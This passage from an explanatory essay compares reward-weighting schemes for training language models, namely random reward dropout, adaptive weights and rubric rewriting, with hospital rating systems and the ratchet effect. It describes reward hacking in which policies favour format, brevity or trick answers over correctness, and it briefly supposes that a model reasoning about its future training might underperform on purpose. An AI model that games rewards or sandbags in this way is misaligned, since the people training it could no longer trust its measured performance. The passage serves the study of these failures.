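|---|---|---|---|---|
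| Correctness alone | 31.0% | 31.0% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Plain sum | 11.9% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3.4% |
| Constant weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 15.5% | 2.7% | 20.0% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary reward dropped half the time | 16.6% | 2.8% | 20.3% | 48.8% |

In every column, random removal did about as well as a small constant weight, including the one case where both worked. This is good evidence that an unpredictable reward had much the same effect on the policy as a smaller one.

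The earlier group of eight wrong answers, four of them short, helps explain the failures. A short answer's advantage is +1 when brevity counts and zero when it doesn't, averaging +0.5. Dropping brevity half the time therefore halves the push towards guessing but never reverses it. If one of the long answers is right, its advantage averages +1.71 and that of the short wrong answers +0.20, whereas under the plain sum they would tie. Random removal, like a small constant weight, helps mainly on problems the model can already solve sometimes.

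When Li and colleagues rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together, random removal left accuracy at 1.6% for the smaller model and 1.8% for the larger one, the same as with the plain sum. In a 30-part rubric, a trick that satisfies one criterion has to compete with answers that satisfy the other 29. But on problems the model couldn't solve, it had no correct answers to compete with short or negative ones.

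### Raising the weight on whatever lags

Instead of drawing weights at random, a designer can raise the weight on whichever goal is doing worst. Yuan and colleagues did this to prevent the collapse in which Qwen3-4B gave up accuracy for format and length. After each training step, they calculate a priority for every reward and turn the priorities into weights:

priority = shortfall × instability × lack of progress

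weight = number of rewards × priority ÷ sum of all priorities

Shortfall grows as a reward's recent average drops below the mean for all the rewards. Instability is 1 plus the reward's standard deviation divided by its average. Lack of progress is greatest when the average is falling.

Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.3, format and length each average 0.9, and none of these averages is changing. Yuan and colleagues' default settings then give accuracy a weight of 2.6 and the other two 0.2 each. A wrong answer with perfect format and length earns 0.4 points, while a right answer that fails on both earns 2.6.

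| Qwen3-4B, average over three tests (0–100) | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal, constant weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Adaptive weights prevented the loss of accuracy and raised it about five points above the model's starting level, but format and length scores were about a quarter lower than with equal weights. The tradeoff was sharpest on the hardest test, where accuracy rose from 6.8 to 32.0 and format fell from 93.4 to 42.7 because long solutions often ran out of room before closing their tags. DeepSeek-Math's format score fell only from 97.8 to 97.2.

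With a constant accuracy weight twice as large as each of the others, accuracy reached only 45.9. A heavier constant weight might have done better, since the adaptive formula can go far beyond two to one. The adaptive formula probably also helped because it gives accuracy more weight as soon as accuracy lags, whereas the constraint that Li and colleagues tested lowered the weight on brevity only after short answers had become common.

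However, the formula doesn't treat accuracy as the primary goal. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 4.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers before training were correct and 0.5% were negative. With those averages, Yuan and colleagues' formula would initially give negative answers about three times the weight of correct ones. A designer can counter this by multiplying the priorities by fixed preferences, but must then decide which goal matters most.

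### Rewriting the rubric during training

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, change the criteria as well as the weights. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and deleted the content that each criterion required, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, partly because the criteria were loosely worded. For example, a remark that guidelines vary by region can satisfy the criterion "considers the patient's location", when the rubric's author wanted the model to ask where the patient lives.

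Their method trains in stages. Between stages, it raises the weight on types of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that keep optional criteria from outweighing essential ones. A language model also uses the policy's recent answers to find ambiguities and propose clearer wording. Fan and Yoon warn that this could make the rubric drift towards whatever the policy already does, so they accept a change only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review finds that it preserves the original requirement.

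For HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, training changed 45.2% of the 10,448 criteria at least once. On HealthBench's hardest questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy score rose from 8.83 before training to 13.02, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. Freezing the criteria's wording and weights while keeping the rest of the method lowered the score by 3.17 points, so changing them apparently helped. But a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation reached 13.28 without changing any criteria, and each figure comes from one run.

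Retraining the model on the finished rubric alone produced a score of only 9.04, about 5% of the full gain, compared with 20.7% on a test with dental X-rays. Fan and Yoon suggest that the order of the changes matters, because criteria chosen to correct a policy's late mistakes may not work well at the start. If they are right, a developer can't simply save the final rubric and reuse it.

### Targets that follow past performance

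Rules that respond to performance can give people a reason to hold back. Suppose the ministry pays Burford £1 million each year that it beats its previous score. Burford scores 40 and could reach its limit of 50 at once, but it would then earn one bonus and never another, whereas improving by one point a year would earn it ten.

This is the ratchet effect, well known from Soviet planning. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". They also cite research that found clear ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s. The effect depends on managers expecting to stay, since a manager who is leaving next year has no reason to hold improvements back.

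A common target for every hospital removes this incentive but gives hospitals already above the target a reason to let their performance fall to it. CMS partly avoids both problems in its nursing home ratings by raising the thresholds based on the average improvement of all homes. No single home can change that average much by holding back.

Adaptive weights would create a similar temptation for a hospital. A hospital that planned to improve survival could let survival fall first, so that the later improvement counted for more.

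GRPO also makes the average an answer must beat rise as the policy improves, but the policy gains nothing by holding back. A deliberately weak answer scores below the others in its group, so training makes it rarer, and its reward doesn't depend on how hard later targets will be. Yang and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Fan and Yoon report nothing like a ratchet effect, but none of their experiments was designed to detect one. The effect would be more likely in a model that could reason about its own future training.

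### Comparing and contesting the results

Changing the weights can make a hospital appear to improve when nothing about it has changed. Suppose the ministry gives half the weight to satisfaction instead of survival, and a quarter to each of the other two measures. Ashby falls from 62.5 points to 50 and loses a star, while Carrow rises from 50 to 75 and gains one.

In *Ranking Academic Research Performance*, Dixon and Hood (2016) construct a similar example in which a university climbs from fourth place to second over three rounds without doing better research. They also cite a simulation in which small changes to measures and weights greatly altered the grades of English hospitals and local authorities. Raters who keep correcting their formula may make it more accurate, but they can no longer tell whether anyone has improved. If they change it often enough, only a few experts will understand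 it.

Secret rules are also hard to contest. SCAN Health Plan won its case over Medicare star ratings by arguing that the agency had misapplied published rules. A hospital can't check its rating against a formula it has never seen. Publishing the formula afterwards would let it check the arithmetic, but only if the rater kept the evidence and allowed appeals. According to Dixon and Hood, Britain's research assessment allowed no appeals, and its records were destroyed as soon as the rankings appeared.

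These drawbacks are smaller in training, where developers don't have to give the policy fair notice and can score saved answers again. In Rubric Dropout, the judge marks every criterion even when some don't count, so the full score is available at each step. With adaptive weights, developers have to track each reward separately, because the total can change while the answers stay the same. The wrong but tidy answer that earned 0.4 points in the earlier example, for instance, would have earned 2 under equal weights.

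A ministry could likewise publish every sub-score and recalculate past ratings with the latest weights. Hospitals could then compare their results over time, but they still couldn't object to the weights before the ministry used them.
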